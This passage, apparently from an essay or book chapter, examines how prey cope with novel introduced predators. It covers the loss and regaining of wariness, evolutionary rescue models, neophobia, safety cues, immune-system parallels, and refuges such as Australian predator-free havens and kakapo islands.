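Extinction could also make naivety decline slowly among surviving prey populations without any population adapting. Suppose that half of all prey populations recognise a new predator from the start, the other half never do, and 1% of the remaining naive populations die out in each generation. After 200 generations, about 13% of the naive populations remain, so about 88% of the surviving populations recognise the predator, up from 50%. In a meta-analysis, this could look as if populations were gradually losing their naivety.

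*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* argues that no predator can stay novel forever, because prey that don't go extinct must learn or adapt. That is probably true where naivety is deadly, but prey can stay naive for a long time if the predator kills few of them. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* cites a Pacific island skink that responds to the smell of Pacific rats, which it has lived with for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats. But Smith and colleagues cite a study in which skinks that had also lived with Pacific rats for thousands of years did avoid ship rats.

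### How defences disappear

Prey can lose a defence about as fast as the frogs and mussels gained one. Conservationists moved northern quolls, an endangered Australian marsupial, to an island without cats or dingoes. *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) describes an experiment in which quolls had to put their snouts through a hole in a box to reach food, and some of the holes were lined with cat or dingo fur. Quolls from the mainland avoided the scent, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met a predator. After only 13 generations on the island, the quolls there no longer avoided it.

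The captive-born young still avoided the scent, so inexperience alone can't explain the island quolls' behaviour. Biologists explain such losses by relaxed selection. When predators disappear, careless animals no longer get eaten, but wary animals still lose feeding time and so may leave fewer young than the careless ones.

A simple calculation shows how strong selection against wariness would have to be. Suppose young inherit their parent's wariness, 90% of the founders are wary, and wary animals leave 30% fewer young than careless ones. The ratio of wary to careless animals starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by 30% each generation. After 13 generations, it is 9 × 0.7¹³, or about 0.09 to 1, so only 8% of the population is wary. If wary animals leave just 5% fewer young, 82% are still wary after 13 generations. So either wary island quolls left far fewer young than careless ones, or something else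 contributed, such as founders that happened to be unusually bold.

If the multipredator hypothesis is right, selection for defences weakens less where other predators remain. Tammar wallabies may be an example. Blumstein, Daniel and Springett (2004), in *A Test of the Multi-Predator Hypothesis*, studied wallabies that people had taken to New Zealand, where they lived without predators for 130 years. Wallabies in larger groups can usually spend less time watching for danger, because others are watching too, but the New Zealand wallabies did not adjust their vigilance to group size.

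Yet tammar wallabies from another population, isolated from predatory mammals for 9,500 years, still respond to the sight of such predators. The hypothesis would explain this if birds of prey continued to hunt the wallabies. Blumstein (2002) adds that large carnivores have evolved to look alike, so prey may need to respond to only a few shared features. The two findings concern different behaviours, so they don't prove that the remaining predators caused the difference between the populations.

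European rabbits in Australia fit the same idea. In *Antipredator behavior of European rabbits by day and night*, Di Stefano, Weston and colleagues (2026) walked towards rabbits at sites with foxes and cats, with cats only, and with neither. The rabbits showed strong defences by day and night, perhaps because birds of prey hunted at every site. But managers had removed the cats and foxes from the fenced reserves only about 6 to 16 years earlier, which may have been too recent for the rabbits to have lost much of their defences.

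Living near people can weaken defences too. In *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020) combined studies of urban, captive and domesticated animals. Defences began to weaken in the first generation and reached their lowest level after about 30 generations in domesticated animals and about 90 in urban ones. The decline in captive animals was not statistically significant. Wallach and colleagues cite this work but give a faster figure, saying that defences are reduced within 20 generations on average.

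Relaxed selection explains only part of this change. Farmers also breed from docile animals, bold animals may be more likely to move into cities, and individuals get used to people. Getting used to people might leave an animal's fear of other predators intact. But some animals, such as the quolls, have clearly lost defences against real predators, which is a problem for conservationists who keep threatened species in fenced reserves or on islands. Woylies, another small relative of the kangaroo, had weaker defences if they came from a predator-free reserve than from a wild population, according to *The quick and the dead*.

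### The race between adaptation and extinction

A new predator reduces the number of prey while the survivors adapt. If a population of 10,000 animals falls by 30% each generation, about 3,400 are left after three generations and 1,200 after six, so a population that adapts at the frogs' pace still has plenty of animals. Fewer than 100 remain after 13 generations, so adaptation that takes 200 generations comes far too late. For 100 animals to remain after 200 generations, the population could shrink by no more than about 2.3% per generation. Prey that adapt this slowly can therefore survive only if their naivety does them little harm, or if something else, such as a refuge, keeps their numbers up.

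In reality, the decline slows as prey adapt. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled this in 1995. In their model, a sudden change in the environment leaves a gap between the population's average trait and the trait that would now be best. For the frogs, the trait could be the speed of development. While the gap is large, deaths exceed births. Natural selection closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each generation. The share is larger when animals vary more and pass on more of that variation to their young. If the gap becomes small enough before the population dies out, the population starts to grow again, which biologists now call evolutionary rescue.

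If d is the gap at the start and k is the share of it that remains after one generation, the gap after t generations is kᵗd. The population then changes according to

ln(Nₜ₊₁/Nₜ) = r − c(kᵗd)²,

where N is the number of animals, r is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, and c measures how much harm a given gap does. The following table applies this to 10,000 animals that at first decline by 30% per generation and would grow by 10% if they were perfectly adapted.

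| Share of the gap closed each generation | Generations to close 90% of the gap | Lowest number of animals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 6,100, after 3 generations |
| 10% | 22 | 3,100, after 8 generations |
| 2% | 114 | 48, after 39 generations |
| 1% | 229 | Extinct after about 45 generations |

The first row roughly matches the frogs' pace, and the last is close to the 200-generation average. A population that drops to 48 might recover in theory, but small populations can die out through bad luck, such as a drought or a year when nearly all the young are male. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore also considered how long a population would stay below a critical size at which such accidents become a serious threat.

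The model assumes that adapting solves the problem, which isn't always true. When golden eagles colonised islands off California, the native island foxes soon became active at different times, but *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* reports that the foxes kept declining.

### What improves the odds

A larger population has more time to evolve a defence. In the table, a population of one million that closed 2% of the gap per generation would fall to about 4,800 instead of 48. But if a population keeps losing 30% per generation, starting with ten times as many animals delays extinction by only six or seven generations.

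It also helps if some animals already have the right trait. Suppose that wary animals increase by 10% per generation while naive ones decline by 30%, and that the young take after their parents. If 10 out of 10,000 animals are wary at the start, the population falls to about 72 before it recovers. If 100 are wary, it never falls below about 440. If none are, recovery depends on a mutation or on wary animals arriving from elsewhere. Large populations have an advantage here too, because they are more likely to include a few animals with a rare trait.

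Populations that have lost most of their defences may still be able to recover them. Geffroy and colleagues found that domesticated populations still contained both wary and unwary animals after 30 generations, when average wariness had stopped falling. If predators returned at that point, natural selection could favour the wary animals. Geffroy and colleagues expect this variation to shrink later, so a population that has lived safely for longer may be less likely to recover.

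Uneven exposure can also give prey more time to adapt. In Lombardy, natural and artificial barriers kept crayfish out of some isolated waters, and many foothill ponds without crayfish lie among ponds that have them. Frogs from the safe ponds could replace losses elsewhere while the exposed populations adapted. But they would also bring genes for slower development, so too many of them could hinder adaptation.

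Moseby proposed creating this kind of partial exposure deliberately by letting threatened animals live with a small, controlled number of introduced predators. The experiments with bettongs and cats are based on this idea. The predators have to kill enough unwary animals to favour wary ones, but not so many that the population collapses. Without control, introduced predators often become very numerous, because they have left behind the larger predators, competitors and parasites that once limited them, or because other introduced species provide food.

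## Caution towards everything new, and reliance on signs of safety

Prey need time to learn about a new predator, and usually more time to evolve a defence against it. In the meantime, avoiding anything unfamiliar, which biologists call neophobia, could help them survive. So could staying hidden until they have evidence that it is safe to come out. They can do either without knowing anything about the predator.

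In the small game with attacks A, B and C, the defender had no guard against C because she had never thought of it. If she were neophobic, she would still withdraw from C, as long as it looked unfamiliar.

### How danger makes prey afraid of new things

In 2013, Grant Brown and colleagues showed that signs of danger can make fish and tadpoles neophobic, or fearful of new things, within days. They exposed the animals to chemicals from injured members of their own species several times a day for four days. *Living in a risky world* (Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) reports that these animals then feared any new smell, while animals kept in safer conditions did not. The chemicals indicated that something was attacking nearby, but not what it was. In such a place, an unfamiliar smell is more likely to come from a predator, so prey benefit from hiding more readily.

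Ferrari and colleagues studied young whitetail damselfish, which drift in the open ocean before they settle on coral reefs. Predators eat 60 to 90% of them as they settle. Newly caught fish became less active and ate less when they smelled an unfamiliar predator, an unfamiliar plant-eating fish or almond extract, but not when they smelled plain seawater. Damselfish that had spent ten days in a safe tank ignored all of these smells.

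The timing of the danger also mattered. After four days of alarm cues, newly caught fish stayed neophobic for at least two weeks. Fish that first spent ten days in safety also became neophobic after the same treatment, but the effect was gone a week later.

Even laboratory animals can become neophobic. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) studied fish whose ancestors had lived in laboratories for generations. Fish given 15 doses of alarm cue over five days then reacted fearfully to the smell of rainbow trout, which they had never met, while fish given only water did not.

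Danger does not always make prey wary of everything new. Meuthen, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *High background risk induces risk allocation rather than generalized neophobia*, found that fathead minnows responded to high risk by rationing their caution. If danger lasts long enough, prey have to feed during it or starve. McCormick, Chivers and colleagues (2017), in *Habitat degradation disrupts neophobia in juvenile coral reef fish*, found that damselfish in live coral became neophobic after smelling alarm cues, but that degraded coral disrupted this response.

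### Does it save lives?

Ferrari and colleagues put damselfish into outdoor pools in groups of four, added one predator to each pool, and counted the survivors 22 hours later. Fish that had experienced alarm cues survived better with both lizardfish, which ambush their prey (p = 0.001), and moon wrasse, which chase it (p = 0.018). Caution towards new things (neophobia) may not fully explain this, because these fish also reacted about 60% faster when an object fell into the water beside them.

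The benefit also appeared in the wild. For *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey* (2015), Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues raised young reef fish under high or low risk and trained some to recognise predators. Being raised under high risk and being trained each improved survival, and neither changed the effect of the other. So general caution helped even the fish that had learned what a predator smelled like.

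Tadpoles can benefit from signs of danger they experienced before hatching. Crane, Chivers and Ferrari (2018), in *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, added an extract of crushed tadpoles to the water around wood frog eggs twice a day. Two weeks after the eggs hatched, the team gave each of 13 fishing spiders one tadpole from these eggs and, in a separate trial, one from eggs that had received only water. The tadpoles exposed to the extract survived nearly twice as long (p = 0.036), and more of them were still alive after 36 hours (p = 0.025). But when the team ran the same experiment with 13 adult diving beetles, the two groups survived equally well.

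The predators in all these tests were native, so they weren't novel in the strict sense. Crane and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which wood frog tadpoles faced non-native trout and crayfish, and those that had experienced danger did worse. With trout, 15% of the tadpoles from high-risk eggs survived, compared with 38% of those from low-risk eggs.

Crane and colleagues think that danger makes tadpoles less active, which protects them from ambush predators but makes them easier for a pursuing predator to catch. However, tadpoles raised under high risk in the earlier experiment were more active than the others, and the damselfish survived better with both an ambusher and a pursuer. So it isn't clear whether the tadpoles did badly because trout and crayfish were new to them or because these predators chase their prey. Either way, their form of caution didn't suit the predator,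 which is something like level 2 naivety.

### Which animals are neophobic, and what counts as new

Some species are more neophobic than others even without recent danger. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,439 birds of 136 species, measuring how much longer each bird took to touch familiar food when a strange object lay beside it. Species with specialised diets were more neophobic than generalists, perhaps because avoiding new foods keeps a species' diet narrow. Migratory species were more neophobic than those that stay in one place. Migrants have little time to get to know the many places they pass through, where new things may be more dangerous. The test used objects rather than predators, so it doesn't show which species would best survive a new predator.

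It is also hard to say what "new" means to an animal. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, argue that animals never perceive anything as completely new, and that the brain instead places each thing on a map of past experiences, near the ones it resembles. In their model, which is based mainly on research on mammals, neophobia depends on three things: inborn fears, fears that spread from one bad experience to similar things, and the gradual suppression of fears that prove groundless.

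If they are right, neophobia depends more on recognition than it seems to. As in the cue-similarity hypothesis, a new predator that looks like something harmless might cause no alarm.

### What neophobia costs

The most obvious loss from avoiding new things is food. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, placed a white plastic box containing fish flakes in 42 pools along two rivers with many predators in Trinidad. In about a fifth of the pools, no guppy entered the box within five minutes in any trial. A hiding guppy also cannot court a mate or defend a territory.

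Neophobia can also delay learning and problem-solving, according to evidence cited in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic* (2013). An animal that keeps away from a new object has little chance to find out what it is. However, Thapa and colleagues cite several experiments in which prey from dangerous surroundings learned about predators better or remembered them for longer. So neophobia may mainly slow learning about opportunities.

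In an unfamiliar tank, the zebrafish that had experienced alarm cues also swam less than the others and spent more time near the bottom, which researchers treat as signs of anxiety. Over eight minutes, fish from safe conditions began to swim around more, but the high-risk fish did not.

Whether neophobia is worth these drawbacks depends, as with other false alarms, on how common danger is. Prey on an island where new things are almost never harmful would do better without it until a predator arrived.

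### Waiting for signs of safety

Neophobic prey hide when something unfamiliar appears. Prey could instead hide by default and come out only when they have evidence of safety. *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) models how valuable such evidence is.

They distinguish danger cues from safety cues by when each is most precise. A danger cue is most precise when risk is high. Prey that see a predator up close can judge the danger well, but prey that see no predator might be safe or might have overlooked one. A safety cue is most precise when risk is low. For example, birds might sing more the safer they are, but fall silent once danger is moderate. A listener could then tell very safe conditions from fairly safe ones, but not moderate danger from extreme danger.

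In the model, an animal lives through 20 periods and chooses how hard to forage in each. Its effort, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and equals its chance of finding food. The chance that a predator kills it is

P(killed) = kμε^τ,

where μ is the current risk, from 0 to 1, and k is how dangerous the predators are in general. The exponent τ sets how the danger grows with effort. If τ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the chance of death. An animal that survives to the end reproduces in proportion to the food it has found.

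The animal cannot observe μ directly. In each period it receives either a danger cue or a safety cue and uses it to update its estimate of the risk. Luttbeg and colleagues drew both cues from bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1:

| | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Danger cue | μ | v + (1 − μ)n |
| Safety cue | 1 − μ | v + μn |

Here v is the variance that both cues always have, and n sets how much more each cue has where it is least precise. With v = 0.01 and n = 0.4, for example, the danger cue's variance is 0.01 at the highest risk and 0.41 at the lowest. The safety cue has the reverse pattern, so neither is more precise overall. Even so, animals generally did best when they attended only to the safety cue.

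The last period shows why. Suppose that τ = 1 and the animal has already found x units of food. Its expected reproduction is (1 − kμε)(x + ε), which is highest when

ε = (1 − kμx)/(2kμ),

or at the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If k = 0.75 and x = 5, the animal should forage as hard as it can when μ is below 0.19 and hide when μ is above 0.27. It gains nothing from a danger cue that separates a risk of 0.7 from a risk of 0.9, because it should hide in both cases. But a safety cue that separates 0.1 from 0.3 determines whether it should eat. In the middle of the model's 20 periods, Luttbeg and colleagues similarly found that the best choice was to hide whenever the estimated risk was above about 0.4.

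An animal that has found no food by the last period (x = 0) has nothing to lose, so it should forage at full effort until μ reaches 0.67. It can therefore make better use of a danger cue. The safety cue also lost most of its advantage when the model had animals turn food into offspring immediately, because they had no stored food to protect. Its advantage grew when predators were more dangerous, because prey then had reason to hide over a wider range of risk.

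Some animals seem to use signs of safety. Luttbeg and colleagues cite experiments in which crabs ate more clams when they heard snapping shrimp feeding than when they heard nothing, and house finches returned to their food sooner if they saw other birds eating. In Tasmania, traps scented with the droppings of Tasmanian devils tended to catch more swamp rats, possibly because devils keep cats away. But Luttbeg and colleagues knew of no measurements showing that such cues are more precise when risk is low.

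### When a calm neighbour is naive too

The model does not include novel predators. Its prey know how each cue relates to risk, and that relationship never changes. A novel predator can change that relationship, because a neighbour that doesn't recognise the predator will keep feeding beside it.

Suppose prey put the chance of a predator nearby at 20%. A neighbour feeds calmly 90% of the time when no predator is near and 10% of the time when a familiar predator is near. If the neighbour is calm, the chance of a familiar predator falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%. But if the predator is new and the neighbour does not recognise it, the neighbour is calm 90% of the time whether or not the predator is there, so the chance stays at 20%. It would stay at 20% even if a hundred equally naive neighbours were calm, but prey that trusted those neighbours as usual would feel almost certain of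 being safe.

A calm neighbour is better evidence of safety if its species has lived with the predator. In general, a safety cue protects prey from a novel predator only if the predator's presence would remove the cue. Hiding by default helps only as long as nothing falsely signals safety.

### How the immune system meets unknown attackers

The immune system faces a similar problem, because viruses and bacteria evolve much faster than the animals they infect. Part of its solution is to learn what belongs to the body and treat much of the rest with suspicion. (Permission lists in computing, which block every program that nobody has approved, use a similar default.)

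T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that bind to fragments of protein. Each developing T cell builds its receptor by joining pieces of genes largely at random, so the range of receptors doesn't depend on which diseases the body or its ancestors have met. Some of these receptors inevitably bind to the body's own proteins. The cells mature in the thymus, an organ that displays fragments of those proteins, and most cells that bind strongly to these fragments die there. So if a T cell binds strongly to something after leaving the thymus, that thing is probably foreign.

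A simplified calculation shows how this can detect unknown attackers without any description of them. Let p be the chance that a random receptor binds to any particular fragment. If the thymus displays S fragments, a receptor binds to none of them with probability (1 − p)^S. If R different receptors survive, the chance that none binds to a new virus's fragment is (1 − p)^R, or roughly e^(−pR). With p at 1 in 100,000 and S at 10,000, about 90% of receptors survive. A million survivors would then miss only about one new fragment in 22,000.

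This defence is slow, because only a few cells match a new virus and they need days to multiply. The body also cannot attack everything foreign, because food is foreign too. So T cells usually need a second signal from other immune cells, which respond to signs of infection such as molecules that many bacteria share. These molecules work much like the labels that prey may use to recognise predators.

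The drawback is autoimmunity. Some T cells that bind to the body's own proteins escape from the thymus, and in some people they attack healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, they destroy the cells that make insulin. Autoimmune diseases affect roughly 5 to 10% of people. Stricter screening in the thymus would let fewer of these cells escape, but it would also remove receptors that the body might need against a future virus.

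The calculation also assumes that the virus's fragments are unrelated to the body's own. If a fragment closely resembles one of the body's, the thymus has probably removed the receptors that would have bound to it. Some pathogens benefit from resembling the body. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the bacterium that causes strep throat, can cover itself in hyaluronic acid, which is also common in human tissue. Attacking a pathogen that resembles the body can also harm the body. *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, carries sugars like those on human nerves, and the immune response to it occasionally damages the nerves and causes paralysis.

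Natural killer cells, another type of white blood cell, rely on something close to a safety cue. Healthy cells display proteins called MHC class I, and natural killer cells tend to spare cells that display them. Cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, removes these proteins from the cells it infects. This helps hide the virus from T cells but should expose it to natural killer cells. But the virus makes an imitation of MHC class I that can restrain some natural killer cells.

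Tumours grow from the body's own cells, so they look familiar to the immune system. Many also display PD-L1, a protein that normally stops T cells from damaging healthy tissue. Drugs that block this signal help some patients' T cells attack their tumours, but can also make those cells attack healthy organs.

### Habituation, imitation and gradual change

Prey that stayed afraid of everything new would starve. Feyten and colleagues expect prey to lose their fear of a new cue once they learn that it is harmless. But a dangerous animal can seem harmless for a long time. If a predator attacks on one visit in 50, prey have about a two-thirds chance of seeing 20 harmless visits in a row. Albatross chicks may get used to the cats of Kerguelen in this way. An attacker that could plan might hold back until the defender relaxed.

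Fear can also fade when the danger is real. *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* (2020) cites evidence that animals become desensitised after repeated exposure to risk, although further exposure can bring the fear back. Dorfman and colleagues explain that fear can return because animals learn to suppress it without erasing the old memory, which competes with the new one. The returning fear helps only prey that survive the attack that revives it.

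If an attacker resembles something that prey already ignore, the prey don't have to get used to it first. The zone-tailed hawk of the Americas looks and flies much like the turkey vulture, which mainly eats dead animals. Some biologists think this lets the hawk get closer to small animals that have learned to ignore vultures. Neophobia would not protect these animals, because the hawk does not look new to them. Some attackers can also imitate the signs of safety that a defender relies on, as cytomegalovirus does.

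Gradual change can defeat a defender that keeps updating its idea of what is normal. Suppose the defender raises the alarm when a cue differs from its running average by more than T. After each encounter, it moves the average a fraction a of the way towards the latest cue. If the cue shifts by s each time, the gap between cue and average, g, changes according to

g(next) = (1 − a)g + s.

The gap starts at zero and grows towards s/a without ever exceeding it, so the attacker goes unnoticed as long as s is no greater than aT. If T = 10 and a = 0.2, a shift of 1.5 per encounter produces a gap of at most 7.5. After 100 encounters the cue is 150 units from where it began, 15 times the change that would have caused alarm if made all at once.

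A defender that compared each cue with a fixed starting point would raise the alarm after seven encounters. But it would also raise the alarm at a harmless change of the same size, such as one caused by the seasons.

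## Refuges, barriers and other defences that need no recognition

A recognition-free defence works without the defender identifying the attacker or its method. For example, a burrow too narrow for a mink would protect a water vole inside it even if the vole had no fear of mink. Such a defence still depends on some property of the attacker, in this case its width. Female mink are narrow enough to enter water vole burrows.

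A burrow can protect a vole from a mink only if the vole is inside when the mink arrives. Sih and colleagues distinguish defences that prey use only when they sense danger from fixed defences, which prey have all the time. Prey that don't recognise a predator may never use the first kind, but they still have their fixed defences, and their losses then depend on whether those work against that predator.

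### Refuges and complex habitat

A refuge is a place that an attacker can't enter or where it hunts badly. Sih and colleagues cite reviews suggesting that a predator's effect on different prey species depends more on how the prey behave than on which prey the predator prefers, and that species able to hide or escape survive well. Legge, Woinarski and colleagues (2018), in *Havens for threatened Australian mammals*, report that some Australian mammals have survived despite cats and foxes in the most rugged, rocky parts of their former ranges.

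The central rock-rat once lived from central Australia to the west coast. It now survives at a handful of sites on the tops of one mountain range, and its numbers there are still falling. Rock gives shelter but not much food, so prey have to come out to eat. Blumstein points out in *Fourteen Security Lessons from Antipredator Behavior* that a rodent that never leaves its burrow will starve.

Vegetation is a less certain refuge than rock because it can hide the predator too. When Di Stefano and colleagues walked towards rabbits at night, rabbits far from cover fled more directly towards it, but only at sites without cats and foxes. One possible reason is that, where these predators live, one may be hiding in the cover.

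### Armour and size

Armour and a large body protect prey after an attacker has found it, by making it hard to kill or swallow. The thick shells of Freeman's mussels protected them from green crabs, which break shells open. Sea stars instead pull the two halves of the shell apart, so a mussel needs a strong muscle to resist them.

Cats and foxes mainly hunt mammals that weigh between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, and Legge and colleagues note that the most vulnerable Australian mammals tend to fall in that range. A kangaroo is fairly safe from cats because of its size, even if it knows nothing about them. Wallach and Lundgren, in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, doubt that the two predators have been proven to cause extinctions, and mention studies that reject the idea of a vulnerable weight range. But they say the pattern, if it is real, is the most compelling evidence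 against their position.

Size protects prey only from attackers that have to overpower or swallow them. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, house mice weighing around 35 grams kill Tristan albatross chicks, which can weigh more than 200 times as much. The mice gnaw at a chick over several nights while it sits on its nest and does not resist.

### Staying still

Animals that move less meet fewer predators, but the benefit depends heavily on how the predator hunts. If prey move at speed v and predators at speed u, both in random directions, they meet at a rate roughly proportional to

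√(u² + v²).

Prey that stop moving never run into a predator that waits in ambush. Stopping cuts encounters by about 29% if predator and prey are equally fast, but by only 5% if the predator is three times as fast. Stillness can also hide prey from a predator that hunts by sight, but it does little against one that hunts by smell. Kakapo freeze when alarmed, which probably worked well against the birds of prey they evolved with but works badly against cats.

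Sih and colleagues suggest that prey might benefit from low activity as a general defence, even if a specialised response would work better against any one predator. They did not measure this. The closest measured case may be the cat-exposed bilbies, which moved less and survived better than the others but also spent more time under vegetation.

In streams, prey that keep still near predators also stop leaving the area, so they build up where predators are most common if the current keeps carrying others in.

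### Breeding all at once

Some species produce so many young at once that predators can't eat them all. Periodical cicadas in the eastern United States spend 13 or 17 years underground and then emerge together within a few weeks. In an Arkansas wood where about a million emerged in 1985, Kathy Williams and colleagues estimated that birds ate roughly 15% of them. Eating the same number would have wiped out an emergence of 150,000.

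Emerging in huge numbers at once works against any predator that has a limited appetite and can't multiply fast enough to keep up. The long gap between emergences helps, since birds can't live for 13 years on the food from one good spring. But the cicadas have almost no other defence, and most of those that emerge in the wrong year get eaten.

The passenger pigeon of North America nested in colonies of millions, which probably protected it from hawks and foxes in the same way. In the nineteenth century, hunters learned by telegraph where the colonies were, killed the birds and sent them to cities by rail. A national market could take far more pigeons than hawks and foxes could eat, and the crowding that had protected the birds made them easier to harvest. The last one died in 1914.

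### Many separate populations

A species can survive the loss of a population if it has others elsewhere, but extra populations help only against attackers that can't reach all of them. Suppose each population has a 20% chance of dying out over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three populations is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that destroys every population at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about 5.8%, and even with ten populations it is still about 5%.

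In the 1950s, the entomologist Carl Huffaker kept plant-eating mites on trays of oranges together with mites that hunt them. In simple arrangements, the predators ate nearly all the prey and starved. He then added barriers of petroleum jelly and small posts from which the prey could drift to other oranges on silk threads. The prey kept founding new colonies before the predators arrived, and both species lasted through three cycles of growth and collapse before they died out.

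The greater stick-nest rat once lived in a band across southern Australia. It must have had many populations, but cats and foxes could walk to all of them, and by the 1930s it had disappeared from the mainland. It survived because one population lived on the Franklin Islands, which cover 5.1 square kilometres. Conservationists have since moved some of these rats to three other islands and two fenced areas.

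### Islands and fences

One defence is to separate predator and prey completely. Legge and colleagues counted the havens Australia had in October 2017, defining havens as islands and fenced areas without cats or foxes. They looked for 67 threatened or near-threatened mammal species and subspecies that experts considered highly or extremely vulnerable to the two predators.

| | Islands | Fenced areas |
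|---|---|---|
| Havens holding these mammals | 101 | 17 |
| Total area | 2,152 km² | 346 km² |
| Populations | 139 | 49 |
| Populations already living there | 109 | 6 |
| Populations moved there that lasted at least a year | 30 of 35 | 42 of 60 |

Ten of the 14 most vulnerable kinds survived only in havens. By 2025 the network had grown to more than 100 islands and over 20 fenced areas, according to *Predator-free safe havens* (2025) by South Australia's Department for Environment and Water.

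Tulloch, Jackson and colleagues, in *Effects of different management strategies on long-term trends*, combined 1,808 series of counts of Australian mammals from 2000 to 2017. Populations in havens grew by an average of 680%, to nearly eight times their original size, while unmanaged populations fell by 63%. Where managers put out poisoned bait for predators without excluding them, populations fell by 75% and then recovered to 47% of their 2000 level.

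The comparison makes havens look slightly more effective than they are. Many of their populations began with a few founders in empty habitat, where almost any healthy animal would multiply. The groups also contain different species, and only 13% of the mammals had data from both managed and unmanaged sites. Among those, though, the mammals that increased inside havens declined outside them.

Havens also provide evidence in the dispute over what caused Australia's extinctions. Wallach and Lundgren found that native mammals increased when managers reduced fox numbers, but not when they reduced cat numbers. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* replies that cat control programmes rarely keep numbers down for long, and that comparing places with and without the predators is a fairer test. That seems right, but many fences also keep out rabbits, so predators may not explain the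 whole difference.

The sea is a better barrier than a fence because it needs no repair, but it works only if the predator can't swim that far and nobody brings it by boat. Barrow, Bernier and Dorre islands, off Western Australia, became reserves early in the twentieth century, and each still has four or five of the vulnerable mammal species. People grazed livestock on Faure and Dirk Hartog islands, on the same stretch of coast, and brought cats, and most of the native mammals there disappeared. Managers have since removed the cats from both islands and begun to reintroduce native mammals.

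Fences fail more often. Legge and colleagues list 19 working fenced areas on the mainland and five others that had stopped working or never worked. Those five covered about three times as much land as the 19. In some, managers never got rid of all the cats and foxes. In others, predators got in after the fence was damaged, and most or all of the animals released there died out.

A fence can protect bettongs that don't recognise cats, but its designer has to know that cats are a threat. The fence at Epping Forest in Queensland, which protects wombats from dogs, also stops foxes but lets cats through. New Zealand's fences have to exclude rats and stoats, which makes them harder to build. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub (2026), an Australian research programme, reported on 123 other threatened animals, including frogs, birds and insects, that are vulnerable to introduced species. Only two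 of them live in the large fenced havens. Fences built to stop foxes also don't protect frogs from fungal disease.

### The kakapo

Almost everything about the kakapo makes it vulnerable to mammals, so conservationists have used the sea to keep them apart. All but one of the founders of today's population came from Rakiura, a large island in the south of New Zealand where cats were killing kakapo. In the 1980s and 1990s, conservationists moved the surviving birds to smaller islands.

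In 1995 there were 51 kakapo, 20 of them female. On 1 September 2026 there were 325, according to the New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026), which is an average growth of about 6% a year. The count includes 90 chicks from the 2026 season, which followed an unusually large crop of the rimu berries that kakapo eat, according to Mongabay's *Record kakapo breeding season with 95 rare parrot hatchlings* (2026). Before those chicks were added, the count was 235, lower than the 252 that the department's *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025) gives for 2022. Kakapo may go years without breeding, and some die in the meantime.

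Separation made this recovery possible but didn't produce it alone. Rangers fit every bird with a radio transmitter, watch the nests and feed some of the birds, and they still have to deal with infertile eggs and poor hatching. The islands also don't keep out every threat. In 2019 a fungal lung disease killed nine kakapo on Whenua Hou, one of the three islands where they breed.

### Shelter and preparedness

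Animals that live without predators for long enough lose the ability to live with them. Wariness can fade within about a dozen generations, as it did in the northern quolls, and animals born in a haven have no chance to learn about predators. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, argue that excluding predators therefore makes naivety worse. They note that one or a few predators can ruin a population of threatened prey. In inland Australia, individual cats made a large release of mammals fail even after intensive predator control.

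Competition speeds up the loss. *Exclusion of invasive predators triggers succession, competition and habitat diversification* describes small desert mammals on both sides of a fence that kept invasive predators out. Outside the fence, the mammals rarely competed because predators kept their numbers down, but inside it competition became the main pressure on them. An animal there that stops eating to look around loses food to its neighbours and gains nothing.

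*Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti-predator traits* (Harrison, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) compared woylies inside and outside two fenced havens in Western Australia. The Perup haven has had no mammalian predators since 2010. Woylies there averaged 1,225 grams, compared with 1,440 grams for those outside, and struggled less when handled. They also ate more of the peanuts that the team put out, with or without a piece of fox tail nearby. The Dryandra haven contains western quolls, native predators about as heavy as a woylie. Woylies there behaved much like those outside.

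Harrison and colleagues lean towards crediting the quolls, but there was only one haven of each kind, and the one with quolls was six years younger, so its woylies had had less time to change. Crowding could also explain why the Perup woylies were small. Birds of prey and large lizards hunted in both havens, yet the Perup woylies seem to have lost their defences against mammals. This is hard to reconcile with the multipredator hypothesis, at least in its simple form.

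Conservationists have proposed several ways to keep sheltered animals prepared. Harrison and colleagues suggest keeping native predators inside havens. The controlled exposure to introduced predators that Moseby and colleagues favour, as with the bettongs and cats at Arid Recovery, goes further. (Legge and colleagues still count the paddocks with cats as part of a haven, because the cats are sterilised and closely watched and there is a secure fence around the whole reserve.)

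Whether exposure is worthwhile depends on how often the barrier fails. Let b be the chance of a breach each year, U the share of an unprepared population that a breach would kill, and P the share of a prepared one. Exposure itself kills a share c each year. It then reduces the average number of deaths if

b(U − P) > c.

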